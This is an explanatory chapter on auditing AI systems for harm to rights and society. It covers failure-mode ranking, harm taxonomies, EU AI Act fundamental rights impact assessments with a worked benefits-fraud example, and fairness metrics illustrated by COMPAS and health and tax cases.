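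Makers of medical devices already work this way, because American rules base the required level of control on a device's "intended use". The same piece of wood can be a tongue depressor or a popsicle stick, depending on that use. Raji and colleagues point out that one image-recognition algorithm might likewise identify either cats or tumours, with drastically different risks.

### Ranking possible failures

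No team has time to test for everything. Engineers in aerospace, medical devices and other fields use failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) to find and rank the ways a design could go wrong. The team first gathers known problems from published research, technical documents and the people who built the system. It then works out the cause, effect and priority of each possible failure.

Raji and colleagues knew of no earlier use of failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) on the ethical risks of large-scale AI products. In their adaptation, they count any departure from the organisation's principles as a failure, so a model can fail even if its software runs perfectly. They then rate each risk high, mid or low by combining its severity and likelihood. Severity comes from earlier work such as the social impact assessment. Because likelihood comes partly from testing, the first ratings are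 provisional.

Engineers in other industries often also score how hard a failure would be to detect, and multiply the three numbers. Here is how that might look for three failures of the screening tool, with invented scores from 1 to 5:

| Failure | Severity | Likelihood | Severity × likelihood | Difficulty of detection | All three multiplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The tool gives a safe family a high risk score | 4 | 4 | 16 | 3 | 48 |
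| The tool scores poor families too high, because its data come from public clinics and benefits offices | 4 | 3 | 12 | 5 | 60 |
| The tool gives a child in danger a low risk score | 5 | 2 | 10 | 2 | 20 |

False alarms rank first if the team considers only severity and likelihood. Once it also considers how hard each harm is to detect, bias against poor families ranks first, because each decision looks normal and the pattern appears only when someone compares many families. A failure to flag a child in danger is easier to notice, since a hospital or a second caller may report the case again.

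Both rankings put the failure that can kill a child last, which should concern the team. The scores only give an order, but multiplying them treats a severity of 5 as five times as bad as a severity of 1. A sensible team would therefore test for any potentially fatal failure, whatever its total score. The team can use the ranking to decide what to test first, but not to decide which harms are acceptable.

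FMEA is also poor at identifying harms that occur without any obvious fault. Suppose parents learn that visits to a public clinic feed into the risk score, and some stop taking their children to the doctor. This could happen even if every part of the tool worked as designed. Raji and colleagues therefore recommend adding open "what if" questions, and they cite critics who say governance based solely on risk failed to anticipate the 2008 financial crisis.

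### Where to get a list of harms

A team that relies on brainstorming will mostly find the harms its members already worry about. A published list helps, but Reuel and colleagues note that no taxonomy of social impacts is widely accepted. For their study of developers' reports, they rejected some taxonomies as too detailed to apply, some as too general, and one because it covered only model behaviour.

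They took their seven subjects from Solaiman, Talat and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Social Impact of Generative AI Systems in Systems and Society*, who developed their list in workshops with experts from industry, academia, government and civil society. Those seven are things an evaluator can examine before anyone has decided how to use a model. The full list has five more categories that depend on use:

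- trustworthiness and autonomy
- inequality, marginalisation and violence
- concentration of authority
- labour and creativity
- ecosystem and environment

The list helps auditors notice people who may be harmed without ever using the system, such as content moderators. It also covers harm caused by safety measures. A filter against hateful language can remove words that a minority has reclaimed, and methods for removing harmful content can make a system work worse for marginalised communities.

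The methods for the five categories that depend on use are weaker. For covert surveillance, Solaiman and colleagues suggest counting devices sold or systems deployed, which they call a "brute force measure". They describe measuring how marginalisation affects individuals as ongoing research. The list also has no category for whether someone can challenge a decision, probably the first thing a parent would ask about the screening tool. It covers only generative AI, so a team with a conventional scoring model would have to adapt it.

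NIST, the US standards agency, takes a more organisational approach in its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023). The framework is voluntary and meant for any sector. It divides the work into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. The govern function applies to the whole organisation, so an audit that follows the framework should check whether anyone is in charge of the risks. NIST recognises that AI can harm communities, society and the planet, but the qualities it lists for a trustworthy system are largely properties of the system itself. The system should do its intended job reliably and safely, withstand attacks and faults, protect privacy and keep harmful bias under control. People should be able to understand its outputs and find out who is accountable for them.

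An auditor could tick off every item for the screening tool without asking whether a county should be scoring families at all.

NIST is now revising the framework. In July 2025 the White House told the agency to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. Removing a harm from the framework doesn't prevent it from occurring, so a team that uses the framework should record which version it used and check what the revision leaves out.

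Audit software can also be biased towards what is easy to measure. In *A Multidimensional Approach to Ethical AI Auditing*, Teixeira, Cortés and colleagues (2025) present a tool that checks fairness, explainability, robustness, transparency, bias, sustainability and legal compliance. In one case study, they compared more than 16,000 news articles about the war in Ukraine and treated an outlet as possibly untrustworthy if its coverage diverged sharply from the others. But an outlet can diverge because it is the only one reporting accurately. Even a perfect measure of accuracy would reveal little about how false reports affected public debate.

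UNESCO's *Ethical Impact Assessment* (2023) is mainly for officials who buy AI systems. Before considering properties like those on NIST's list, officials have to say whether they considered ways of reaching their goal without an algorithm, and why they prefer AI. A county that answered honestly might hire more caseworkers instead of buying a screening tool. UNESCO also rules out social scoring and mass surveillance, and asks who has the least power to influence the system. For each possible harm, officials describe the extreme cases in which they would stop the system immediately.

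Buyers often don't know enough to answer the assessment's questions. UNESCO suggests sending some of them to the bidders and using the replies to help choose a supplier, which gives each bidder a reason to overstate its product's merits. The main part of the assessment follows UNESCO's principles, such as safety, fairness, sustainability and privacy. None of its sections is specifically about democracy or the rule of law, though one of the opening questions covers fundamental rights, including the right to a fair trial.

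Those subjects are central to the Council of Europe's *HUDERIA Methodology and Model* (2026). The Council is a human rights organisation separate from the EU, and HUDERIA is its method for assessing how AI affects human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It comes closest to covering what Smuha means by societal harm. The assessment team first collects risk factors, which are conditions that make harm more likely, whether or not they cause it. The team looks for them in the setting where people will use the system, in its design and in the plans for running it. A history of discrimination in child protection would count, even if the developer could find nothing wrong with its model. The team uses the results to help decide how much further work is proportionate, including how far to consult affected people, how closely to assess each right and what to do about the risks.

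HUDERIA's main weakness is that organisations can choose whether to use it and which parts to use, so one can legitimately do the risk analysis and skip the consultation. Its three headings also leave out the environment, so an auditor who starts from them could easily overlook the electricity a model uses.

Fourie (2025) argues in *Beyond Risk* that most AI governance focuses on the risks of individual systems and neglects AI's combined effect on society, including its benefits. Fourie proposes using the UN's Sustainable Development Goals as the list of what to examine, and cites research which found that AI could help achieve 134 of the goals' 169 targets and hinder 59.

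An audit should cover benefits too, because a county that rejects a good screening tool may leave abused children undiscovered. But UNESCO and the Council of Europe already ask assessors to record positive effects, so the objection is stronger against the AI Act, Fourie's main example. The goals may be useful to a national government, Fourie's intended audience, but they are too coarse for auditing one county's tool, because nobody could detect the tool's effect on national poverty.

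For the screening tool, a reasonable plan would be to start with UNESCO's questions about alternatives, use HUDERIA to look for effects on rights and institutions, and check Solaiman and colleagues' categories for anything missing. (For the most capable general-purpose models, Brundage and colleagues propose four risk categories.) The combined list will be too long to examine fully, so the team will have to drop some harms. It should record which ones and why, so that readers of the audit can disagree.

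### Choosing the standard

Once the team knows where to look, it needs a standard for what counts as failing. Raji and colleagues use the organisation's own principles. They cite a count of at least 63 public-private initiatives that had published such principles, and concede that critics find them vague and hard to enforce, but argue that nothing more formal or universal was available. Using these principles also has a practical advantage, because a company can hardly object to being audited against commitments it made itself.

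A company can choose promises that are difficult to break because they are vague. If it promises "fairness", its engineers will want to know how close the error rates for two groups have to be. Raji and colleagues raise this question but suggest only that ethics might develop thresholds like those in safety engineering. The audit team should agree on a number before it sees any results. Otherwise it will be tempted to choose a threshold that the system just meets, especially if its members work for the company.

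The law is a stronger standard because a company can't rewrite it, but it lags behind the technology. The AI Act's requirements for hiring tools, for instance, won't apply until December 2027, although discrimination and data protection law already cover these tools. Some harms to society break no law, and even when a law applies, it may require a measure to be "proportionate" without giving a number that an engineer could test.

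A third option is to judge the system by the aims of the people it affects. MIT Sloan Management Review recommends bringing affected communities and experts together to discuss, in non-technical terms, who could be hurt and how. One tool for this, the Ethical Matrix, grew out of a framework by the bioethicist Ben Mepham and sets out each group's concerns in a table. People who live with a system know things about it that developers and lawmakers don't. A parent, for example, might well be the first to point out that families will avoid the clinic.

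Affected people also disagree. With the screening tool, parents fear wrongful separation, while caseworkers fear missing a child in danger and being overwhelmed by false alarms. A lower cut-off would find more abused children and disrupt more safe families. Raji and colleagues say that choosing between these errors is a question of values, which nobody can answer without stating those values. Consultation can reveal the disagreement but may not settle it, and the youngest children, who have the most at stake, can't take part.

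The three standards work best together. The law sets a minimum that the system must meet whatever its benefits. The company's principles count as additional promises, and auditors check whether the company keeps them. The concerns of affected people help decide which harms to test for and, where the law leaves room, how much of each error to accept. If disagreements remain, someone with the authority to settle them has to choose. For a county's screening tool, that should be an elected official, not the vendor, and the audit report should give the official's reasons.

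### How a harmful tool passes

Suppose a county asks its auditors only whether the screening tool is equally accurate in a rich district and a poor one. In each district, callers have reported 1,000 families, and 30 of them are seriously abusive. In the past, caseworkers in the rich district removed children from only the 30 abusive families. In the poor district, they removed children from all 30 abusive families and from 30 safe ones where they mistook signs of poverty for neglect.

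The county has no direct record of abuse, so the developer trains the tool to predict removals. The tool flags 30 families in the rich district and 60 in the poor one. The auditors compare the flags with the county's records, find no errors in either district, and pass the tool for both accuracy and equal treatment. But the tool has flagged 30 safe families, all in the poor district, and the audit misses them because the records show removals rather than abuse.

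| | Rich district | Poor district |
|---|---|---|
| Families reported | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Families with serious abuse | 30 | 30 |
| Past removals, and families the tool flags | 30 | 60 |
| Errors the auditors find | 0 | 0 |
| Safe families the tool flags | 0 | 30 |

Running more tests on the same records wouldn't help, because the mistake is in the records. The auditors could have found it during scoping or mapping, by treating past discrimination in child protection as a risk factor or by asking a few caseworkers why they had removed those children.

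## Assessing effects on fundamental rights

A city that has listed the harms its fraud model could cause still has to work out how those harms could affect people's rights. EU law will soon require some deployers to do this in a fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA) before they first use a high-risk system.

### Who must carry out a FRIA, and what goes into it

Article 27 of the EU AI Act requires public bodies, providers of public services, and some lenders and insurers to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA). The duty covers only systems listed in Annex III, excluding those for critical infrastructure such as the electricity supply. A public hospital would not need a FRIA for a tumour detector that is high-risk only because it is a medical device.

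The assessment has six elements. For the city's fraud model, they might look like this:

| What the city must set out | What it might write |
|---|---|
| The process in which it will use the system, in line with the system's intended purpose | The model scores all 50,000 households on benefits. Payments to the highest-scoring ones stop while the fraud team investigates |
| How long and how often it will use the system | Every month for two years |
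| The people and groups likely to be affected | Claimants and their children, especially families with irregular earnings |
| The specific risks of harm to them, taking account of the developer's information | Honest families can't pay their rent, and false flags may be concentrated in two districts |
| How it will carry out human oversight, following the developer's instructions | Four caseworkers review the flags and can overrule them |
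| What it will do if a risk materialises, including internal governance and complaints | A named manager restores payments, and claimants can complain by phone or post |

The list doesn't require the city to compare the model with hiring more investigators, or to say in advance what would make it stop using the model, although UNESCO's assessment covers both. Nor does the city have to ask claimants what they think. *Proposing PaFRIA* presents a design for a participatory assessment, drawing on Recital 96, a passage in the Act's preamble that suggests involving stakeholders.

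The duty applies to the first use of a system. In similar cases, a deployer can rely on a FRIA it has already done or on the developer's existing impact assessment. That saves work when two departments use the same model in the same way. But as the supermarket's hiring tool showed, a developer's assessment can miss what happens once a deployer changes the cut-off.

A deployer must update the information if it considers any of the six elements out of date. If the city lowered the score at which it stops payments, for example, it would have to revise its FRIA. This trigger is weak because it depends on the deployer noticing the change and the article sets no review date.

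*Article 27*, the law firm Mishcon de Reya's copy of the provision, also says that the deployer must notify the market surveillance authority of the assessment's results and submit the completed questionnaire, though it may be exempt in some emergencies. The article does not require the authority's approval, so the city can start using the model without waiting for a reply.

None of this happens if the developer has decided that the system isn't high-risk. For *Assessing High-risk Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA) interviewed people who develop, use or study such systems. Some who were discussing the same system disagreed about how to classify it. One of the agency's examples is software that analyses asylum seekers' language to help establish where they come from. A developer might call that a preparatory task and exempt it. The immigration service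 would then not have to carry out a FRIA, even though an uncorrected error could lead it to refuse someone asylum.

### The Commission's draft template

The European Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment* (16 November 2026) presents a draft of the questionnaire that deployers will have to use. The Commission's AI Office wrote the questionnaire with input from FRA, and it follows the structure of Article 27. A draft explanatory notice covers which deployers need a FRIA, when they should do it, and how their duty relates to the developer's obligations.

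Anyone can comment on the draft template until 15 January 2027. The AI Office also asked deployers to volunteer by 4 December 2026 to try the draft on one of their own systems. The duty to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment begins on 2 December 2027. By then the Commission plans to have turned the final template into an online tool, or at least to have adopted the template.

A common form would let regulators compare how twenty cities describe the same vendor's model, but it also makes it easy to fill in boxes without thinking. *A Guide to Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments (FRIA)* (2025), by the civil society organisation ECNL and the Danish Institute for Human Rights, calls the temptation to reduce a FRIA to a checklist "inherently dangerous". The guide insists that the assessment should inform the decision to use a system, not justify it afterwards. A city that follows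 this advice would start before it signs a contract, which is earlier than Article 27 requires.

The template's success will depend partly on how much people learn from filling it in. FRA recommended that guidance on FRIAs always cover privacy and data protection, equality and non-discrimination, and access to an effective remedy. It also wanted the guidance to give examples of the other rights at stake in each high-risk area. Without such examples, the city might describe every practical harm its model could cause but not connect any of them to a right.

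### How Mantelero's method rates each right

APDCAT, the Catalan data protection authority, points out that the Act doesn't specify how to carry out the assessment. A deployer could complete all six elements and still have no consistent way to tell a serious risk from a minor one.

Alessandro Mantelero, a law professor at the Polytechnic University of Turin, has developed a rating method to fill this gap and described its main elements in a 2024 article. *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) and AI* (Mantelero, 2026) adapts the method for researchers who apply for EU funding and for the experts who carry out ethics reviews of their work. The Commission's research department published it in May 2026 with a notice that it isn't official EU guidance. Mantelero describes the method as aligned with the AI Act, so deployers can learn from it, but following it won't prove that they have complied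 with the Act.

The assessor first describes the project and identifies the rights it may affect. A project can affect more rights than its purpose suggests. Mantelero gives the example of an educational companion robot, which may pass on values to the children who use it. This could affect the right to education, the rights of the child, freedom of thought and religion, and cultural diversity. Rijo (2026), in *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing*, reports that an annex to the guidance gives examples from 35 articles of the EU Charter.

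For each right, the assessor rates four things as low, medium, high or very high:

- **Probability:** how likely the harm is
- **Exposure:** how many of the people concerned it could reach
- **Gravity:** how bad it would be
- **Effort:** how hard it would be to overcome the harm and reverse its effects

The assessor combines probability and exposure into likelihood, and gravity and effort into severity, then combines the two results into an overall rating for that right. After choosing safeguards, the assessor repeats the exercise to find the residual risk.

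It makes sense to rate gravity and effort separately because a grave harm can be easy or hard to repair. A family that misses a month's income suffers badly, but the city can pay the money back. If the family has lost its flat in the meantime, repaying the money may not get it back.

Mantelero doesn't turn the levels into numerical scores or average them across rights. Averaging would let good data security offset a serious risk of discrimination. The risks may also affect different people, and stronger encryption for all claimants doesn't help the few who can't pay their rent. The law treats the rights separately too, so a city accused of discrimination couldn't defend itself by showing it had kept everyone's records safe.

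### The city's fraud model, before and after safeguards

The following example applies the method to the city's model. The facts, the definitions of the levels and the grid for combining them are illustrative. A real assessor would use the definitions and grid in the chosen template.

| Level | Probability | Exposure | Gravity | Effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Unlikely | Few of the group | Minor | Easy to put right, for example by correcting a form |
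| Medium | May happen | Some of the group | Significant | Some cost or stress |
| High | Likely | Most of the group | Serious | Great difficulty, for example paying off debts |
| Very high | Almost certain | Nearly all of the group | Extreme | Impossible to put right |

Each combination uses the same grid, which gives the level midway between two ratings, or the higher of the two middle levels if there is no exact midpoint.

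| | Low | Medium | High | Very high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Low** | Low | Medium | Medium | High |
| **Medium** | Medium | Medium | High | High |
| **High** | Medium | High | High | Very high |
| **Very high** | High | High | Very high | Very high |

In a year, the model wrongly flags about 200 honest households out of 50,000. Their payments stop at once, and the letter they receive gives no reason. The developer trained the model on past investigations, most of which took place in two districts with many immigrants. The city also sends the developer full records for every household, including medical details.

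Before any safeguards, the city's ratings look like this:

| Right | Likelihood (probability, exposure) | Severity (gravity, effort) | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social assistance | High (very high, low) | High (high, high) | High |
| Effective remedy | Very high (very high, very high) | High (high, high) | Very high |
| Non-discrimination | High (high, medium) | High (high, high) | High |
| Data protection | High (low, very high) | Medium (medium, medium) | High |

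For social assistance, some honest households will almost certainly lose their payments, but they are few among the 50,000. In the grid, a "very high" probability and a "low" share of households affected give a high likelihood. Losing the rent money is serious and the resulting debts are hard to clear, so severity is high too.

For the right to an effective remedy, the relevant group is the households whose payments stop, none of whom learn why. If the city measured exposure across all 50,000 households, exposure would be low and the overall rating would fall from very high to high, even though the effect on each household would be the same. A fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA) should therefore state which group each rating is based on.

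The city now changes its plans. It keeps paying until a caseworker has checked the claim and any appeal is over, and it sets up an emergency fund for families who lose money anyway. It gives reasons in its letters and explains how to appeal. The developer removes the claimant's district from the model's inputs and receives records only for claims under investigation, without the medical details.

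| Right | Likelihood (probability, exposure) | Severity (gravity, effort) | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social assistance | Medium (medium, low) | Medium (medium, medium) | Medium |
| Effective remedy | Low (low, low) | High (high, medium) | Medium |
| Non-discrimination | High (high, medium) | High (high, medium) | High |
| Data protection | Low (low, low) | Low (low, low) | Low |

The risk of discrimination stays high. The model could still infer the district from other information, such as the rent, and nobody has tested whether honest immigrants receive more false flags than other honest claimants. Until someone tests this, the city has no grounds for a lower rating. If it averaged the four results, it would get "medium", and an official who saw only that word might approve the model without knowing about the discrimination risk.

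The improvement for social assistance is also uncertain, because it depends on caseworkers catching the model's mistakes. If they accept most flags without checking them, the probability returns to very high and the overall rating to high. The city should write down such assumptions so that it can check them once the system is running.

### The Catalan template and software

Deployers who want ready-made forms can use the model from the Catalan Data Protection Authority (2025), which it describes as a methodology, a template and four use cases. Mantelero led the working group of data protection officers that developed the model, so its similarity to his later guidance for researchers isn't independent support for the method.

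The group has since tested the model on a fifth case. The cases come from fields including education, recruitment and health, and one involves the bank CaixaBank. They show that organisations can complete the assessment on real systems, but they do not show that two assessors would reach the same ratings or that the ratings predict harm. In an interview with APDCAT, Mantelero said that the result will always depend on the expert's "skill and judgment".

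In October 2026 the authority released free software for the model. *APDCAT releases free tool scoring AI impact on fundamental rights* (Rijo, 2026) describes how it works. The user describes the system, selects the rights it may affect, gives four ratings for each, and adds safeguards. The program then recalculates the residual risk and exports a report in PDF or Word. It runs entirely on the user's computer, which protects confidential information, but the authority doesn't see the ratings unless someone sends them. The organisation remains responsible for the result.

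The Catalan forms cover how serious each risk is before and after safeguards, which the six elements of Article 27 don't. Deployers will have to submit the Commission's template, but a city could work out its risk ratings with the Catalan software and use them to write better answers in the template.

Many deployers will also need a data protection impact assessment under the GDPR. The *DPIA-FRIA Model Template* from DPD en xarxa, the Catalan network of data protection officers, combines this with the fundamental rights impact assessment. About 40 of its 64 pages cover data protection, and only the last five cover fundamental rights. The page counts exaggerate the imbalance, since the assessor goes through the rights tables again for every right. A short procedure is also more likely to be completed, and the Turin university counts the absence of long checklists among the model's benefits.

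Still, data protection could crowd out other rights. According to Rijo's account of Mantelero's guidance, data protection assessments are already supposed to cover other rights but rarely pay them much attention, and they justify decisions in data protection terms. The risk will grow now that the 2026 amendments let deployers refer to a data protection assessment for parts of a FRIA. For the fraud model, such an assessment would probably deal well with the medical records but might give little attention to the rent.

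### What organisations assess in practice

The best evidence on current practice comes from FRA's December 2025 report. Researchers held 38 interviews with developers, deployers and experts in Germany, Ireland, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden. They asked about systems used in asylum, education, employment, policing and public benefits. They also spoke to 18 members of the public, in focus groups and interviews.

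None of the developers or deployers assessed fundamental rights in a structured way. They mostly looked at data protection, technical performance, and legal or business risks, and some also tested for bias. Compared with FRA's research in 2020, more of them knew that AI could discriminate, but this knowledge didn't necessarily lead to better assessments or safeguards.

Interviewees often overlooked the rights most relevant to their own work. Nobody interviewed about education mentioned the right to education. Nobody in employment mentioned the freedom to choose an occupation, and nobody in law enforcement mentioned the presumption of innocence or the right to a defence. A police force that assessed only privacy and bias could miss the possibility that officers treat a high risk score as evidence of guilt.

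Their safeguards were similarly uneven. Interviewees relied heavily on human oversight, though people tend to defer to a computer's output and have biases of their own. FRA concludes that human oversight can't be the only safeguard, and adds that little evidence exists about which safeguards work. This lack of evidence is a serious problem for any rating method, because an assessor who lowers a rating after adding a safeguard is often guessing how much it will help.

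The interviewees worked on systems in sensitive fields, and the complete absence of structured assessments among them suggests that many deployers will be starting from scratch. The interviews took place between summer 2024 and early 2025, before the rules applied and before any official template existed, so they aren't evidence that organisations were breaking the law. The group was also too small to establish how common good practice is across Europe. Some interviewees asked for templates and training, and several were optimistic that the Act would help them build better systems and compete on equal terms with less careful rivals.

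### Whether rights can be rated at all

A claimant who is denied a hearing has the same claim against the city however many other people are denied one. Yet low exposure can reduce the rating. The method also still relies on a kind of arithmetic, though it uses words, and choosing the grid involves a value judgement. For example, if the illustrative grid rounded down instead of up, the original risk to honest families' income would be medium instead of high.

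Mantelero's method avoids the worst form of this problem because it doesn't let a gain for one right cancel a loss for another. The rest of the problem is manageable if the city uses the ratings only to decide which risks need attention first. A "low" rating doesn't make an unlawful practice lawful, so if the city's letters breach the right to an effective remedy, the city still has to change them. Whether a limit on a right is necessary and proportionate is a legal question that the city should answer separately, with reasons.

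Rating rights separately also leaves conflicts between them unresolved. An assessment of the child protection tool might rate the risks to family life and to children's safety both as "high", and the county would still have to choose between the two kinds of error.

Refusing to rate rights would also cause problems. The city has limited time and money, and without explicit priorities it would probably start with the right its staff know best, which FRA's interviews suggest is data protection.

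### Who checks the deployer's ratings

A city that has already paid for a fraud model has a reason to rate the model's risks as low. Even an honest assessor may know too little to assess them well, and FRA found that developers and deployers struggle to understand and assess risks to rights. The agency believes self-assessment works only alongside independent oversight by bodies with enough money and expertise.

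Written ratings at least give outsiders something specific to challenge. A claimants' organisation could ask why the city lowered the probability of wrongful cuts from very high to medium, and whether it has any evidence that caseworkers overrule the model. But the organisation has to see the assessment first, and the Act doesn't always require full publication. The market surveillance authority will receive the results, but that won't help much if its staff don't have time to read them. In 2024, FRA found that some data protection authorities lacked the resources for their existing duties, and some of these authorities will also supervise high-risk AI.

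Involving affected people earlier would catch some mistakes before they reach a regulator. The city could ask a claimants' organisation to rate the same risks independently, and record where the ratings differ. A former claimant may know better than an official how long it takes to recover from a missed rent payment. The comparison would also make it harder for the city to defend a low rating chosen for convenience, but the conflict of interest would remain because the city would still make the final assessment.

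### Harm spread across many deployers

Article 27 covers each deployer's own use of a system. If 300 cities bought the same fraud model and each wrongly stopped payments to 200 households, every city could reasonably rate exposure as low. Together they would have wrongly cut off 60,000 households, but none of their assessments would include that total. Some families might also stop applying for benefits they are entitled to, and an assessor who counted only current claimants would miss them.

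Although individuals hold rights, assessing effects on those rights can also reveal harm to society. For example, an assessor who considered freedom of assembly could identify the danger of facial recognition at protests, and could include people who stay home because of it in the exposure rating. Mantelero's guidance also begins with the wider interests that the AI Act protects, including democracy and the rule of law. But damage to these shared interests can extend beyond any individual's rights, so the city would do better to add the Council of Europe's HUDERIA.

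Market surveillance authorities could detect some of the cumulative harm, because all 300 cities will notify them on the same form. But they can add up the reports only if each one gives a number, such as "about 200 households out of 50,000", rather than just a rating of "low". Deployers should therefore put the estimated number of people next to each exposure rating, even if the template doesn't require it.

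## Testing whether errors fall unequally on different groups

The city rated its discrimination risk as high because nobody had tested whether the model wrongly flags honest immigrants more often than other honest claimants. To test this, an auditor needs to know whether the model flagged each case, whether the claimant was honest, and which group the claimant belongs to. The auditor then counts the errors in each group separately.

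### How a model passes on average and fails a group

Auditors mostly use three measures for this:

- **False positive rate:** the share of honest people whom the model flags anyway
- **False negative rate:** the share of fraudsters whom the model misses
- **Precision:** the share of flagged people who really are fraudsters

Suppose an auditor tests a fraud model on 10,000 claimants, 8,000 in group A and 2,000 in group B. In each group 5% have committed fraud, and the model catches 80% of those fraudsters. It wrongly flags 5% of honest claimants in A and 15% in B.

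| | Group A | Group B | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudsters caught | 320 | 80 | 400 |
| Fraudsters missed | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Honest people flagged | 380 | 285 | 665 |
| Honest people left alone | 7,220 | 1,615 | 8,835 |
| Accuracy | 94.25% | 84.75% | 92.35% |
| False positive rate | 5% | 15% | 7% |
| False negative rate | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Precision | 46% | 22% | 38% |

The model is right about 92.35% of claimants, but group B, which makes up a fifth of claimants, receives 285 of the 665 false flags, or 43%. An honest claimant in B is three times as likely to be flagged as an honest claimant in A.

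Accuracy is a poor test here anyway. A model that flagged nobody would be 95% accurate, because 95% of claimants are honest.

Suppose the city demands equal error rates, and the developer complies by raising the false positive rate in A to 15%. The two groups now match on all three measures, but accuracy falls to 84.75%, the model flags 760 more honest people, and nobody in B is better off. An auditor who reported only the gap between the groups would count this as a success, so the report should also give the number of people harmed in each group.

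Lowering B's rate to 5% instead would spare 190 honest people. The city should want this, but it may require better data about group B or a higher cut-off that lets more fraud through.

### Why two reasonable tests conflict

Both groups in this example commit fraud at the same rate, known as the base rate. When base rates differ, some measures can't all be equal across groups at the same time.

Call the base rate *p*. The fraudsters whom the model catches make up *p* × (1 − false negative rate) of the group. For each one, the model also flags (1 − precision) / precision honest people. Multiplying these gives the honest people it flags, and dividing by the honest share of the group, 1 − *p*, gives the false positive rate:

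false positive rate = *p* / (1 − *p*) × (1 − precision) / precision × (1 − false negative rate)

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, used this identity to show that if precision is the same in two groups but the base rate isn't, the two error rates can't both be the same. (The exception is a model that makes no false flags at all.)

Suppose 5% of claimants in group A and 10% in group B commit fraud, and the model has a false positive rate of 5% and a false negative rate of 20% in both groups. Precision is then 46% in A and 64% in B, so a flag is stronger evidence against someone in B. To make a flag equally strong evidence in both groups while catching the same share of fraud, the model would have to flag 190 of B's 1,800 honest claimants instead of 90. B's false positive rate would then be 10.6%, about twice A's.

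Many systems produce a score rather than a yes or no. A score is calibrated if people with the same score are equally likely to be fraudsters whichever group they belong to. For example, if 30% of people in A with a score of 7 are fraudsters, 30% of people in B with that score are too. In *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) considered calibration alongside two other conditions, that the average score of honest people is the same in both groups and that the average score of fraudsters is too. They proved that a score can meet all three conditions only if the system predicts perfectly or fraud is equally common in both groups. Even meeting all three approximately requires nearly perfect prediction or nearly equal rates of fraud. The result also applies to scores that people assign by hand.

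An auditor therefore has to choose which error rate to prioritize, based on what a flag does to people. If a flag stops someone's payments, the false positive rate should take priority because honest claimants have the most to lose. The false negative rate matters more when a high score brings extra help, since people the system misses go without it. The auditor should make this choice before seeing the results, as with any other threshold.

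### The COMPAS dispute

The conflict became famous through COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores criminal defendants from 1 to 10 on their risk of reoffending. Broward County in Florida used it mainly to help decide whom to release before trial. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica obtained the county's scores through a public records request and compared them with arrests over the next two years. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* has these figures, which treat a score of 5 or more as a prediction that the person will reoffend:

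| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| People in the sample | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Reoffended within two years | 51% | 39% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| Precision | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica concluded that COMPAS was biased because, among defendants who did not reoffend, black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to get a higher-risk score. Northpointe, which made the tool, replied that its precision was about the same for both groups. Flores and other academics checked the scores for calibration and found that they passed.

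Both sides' figures were broadly right. If precision were 61% and the false negative rate 37% for both groups, which are roughly the overall figures, Chouldechova's identity would give false positive rates of 42% for black defendants and 26% for white defendants. The difference in base rates alone would therefore produce most of the gap that ProPublica found. This doesn't excuse the gap, because calibration doesn't help a defendant who was rated high risk but would not have reoffended.

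ProPublica made a mistake when preparing the data. According to *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019), correcting it lowers the overall two-year reoffending rate from 45.1% to 36.2%. The mistake also affects precision but has little effect on the false positive and false negative rates, so the main finding still holds.

A harder problem is that "reoffended" here means that police arrested the person again. If police arrest black people more readily for the same conduct, the base rates partly measure policing, and a score that matches them will be calibrated to rearrest rather than reoffending. Nobody could determine from the county's records whether police do this.

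### When the system predicts the wrong thing

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) did overcome the limits of American health care records. It examined a commercial algorithm that hospitals were using to choose patients for a programme that gives people with complex needs extra nursing and appointments. The study used the scores of 6,079 black and 43,539 white patients at one large hospital, together with their diagnoses, test results and costs.

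Patients with scores above the 97th percentile qualified automatically. At that score, black patients had 4.8 chronic illnesses on average and white patients 3.8, so a black patient had to be sicker to get the same help. The algorithm predicted how much a patient would cost, and the health system spent less on black patients because they had worse access to care. Removing the disparity would have raised the black share of automatically selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%.

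The mistake was using cost as a measure of need. Obermeyer and colleagues could see it only because they had separate evidence of how ill people were. An auditor who compared the scores with costs would have found little wrong.

The US tax agency, the IRS, made a similar choice about what to predict. Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (*Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*, 2024) studied about 148 million tax returns and 780,000 audits. They estimate that the agency audited black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of everyone else, although it doesn't record race. Much of the disparity was among people who claim a tax credit for low-paid workers. For this group, the agency's main selection model was designed to find overclaimed credits. In simulations, selecting returns with the most unpaid tax of any kind would have led the agency to audit black claimants less often than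 others, because non-black people who hid business income owed most of the largest sums.

That model would also have found more unpaid tax, but each audit would have cost more. So the IRS might have had a defensible reason for its choice, but it was a policy decision, and an auditor should ask who made it. An auditor of the city's fraud model should similarly ask whether "fraud" includes a family's honest mistake on a complicated form.

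### Small groups and unknown outcomes

The 15% false positive rate in group B is based on 1,900 honest people, so chance has little effect on it. The 95% confidence interval, the range of true rates reasonably compatible with the data, runs from about 13% to 17%. If the auditor had data on only 60 honest people in B and the model flagged nine, the rate would still be 15%, but the interval would run from 8% to 26%.

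Estimates can also be imprecise for a large group, because each measure uses only part of the group. B has 2,000 members, but its false negative rate depends only on its 100 fraudsters, so the interval is 13% to 29%.

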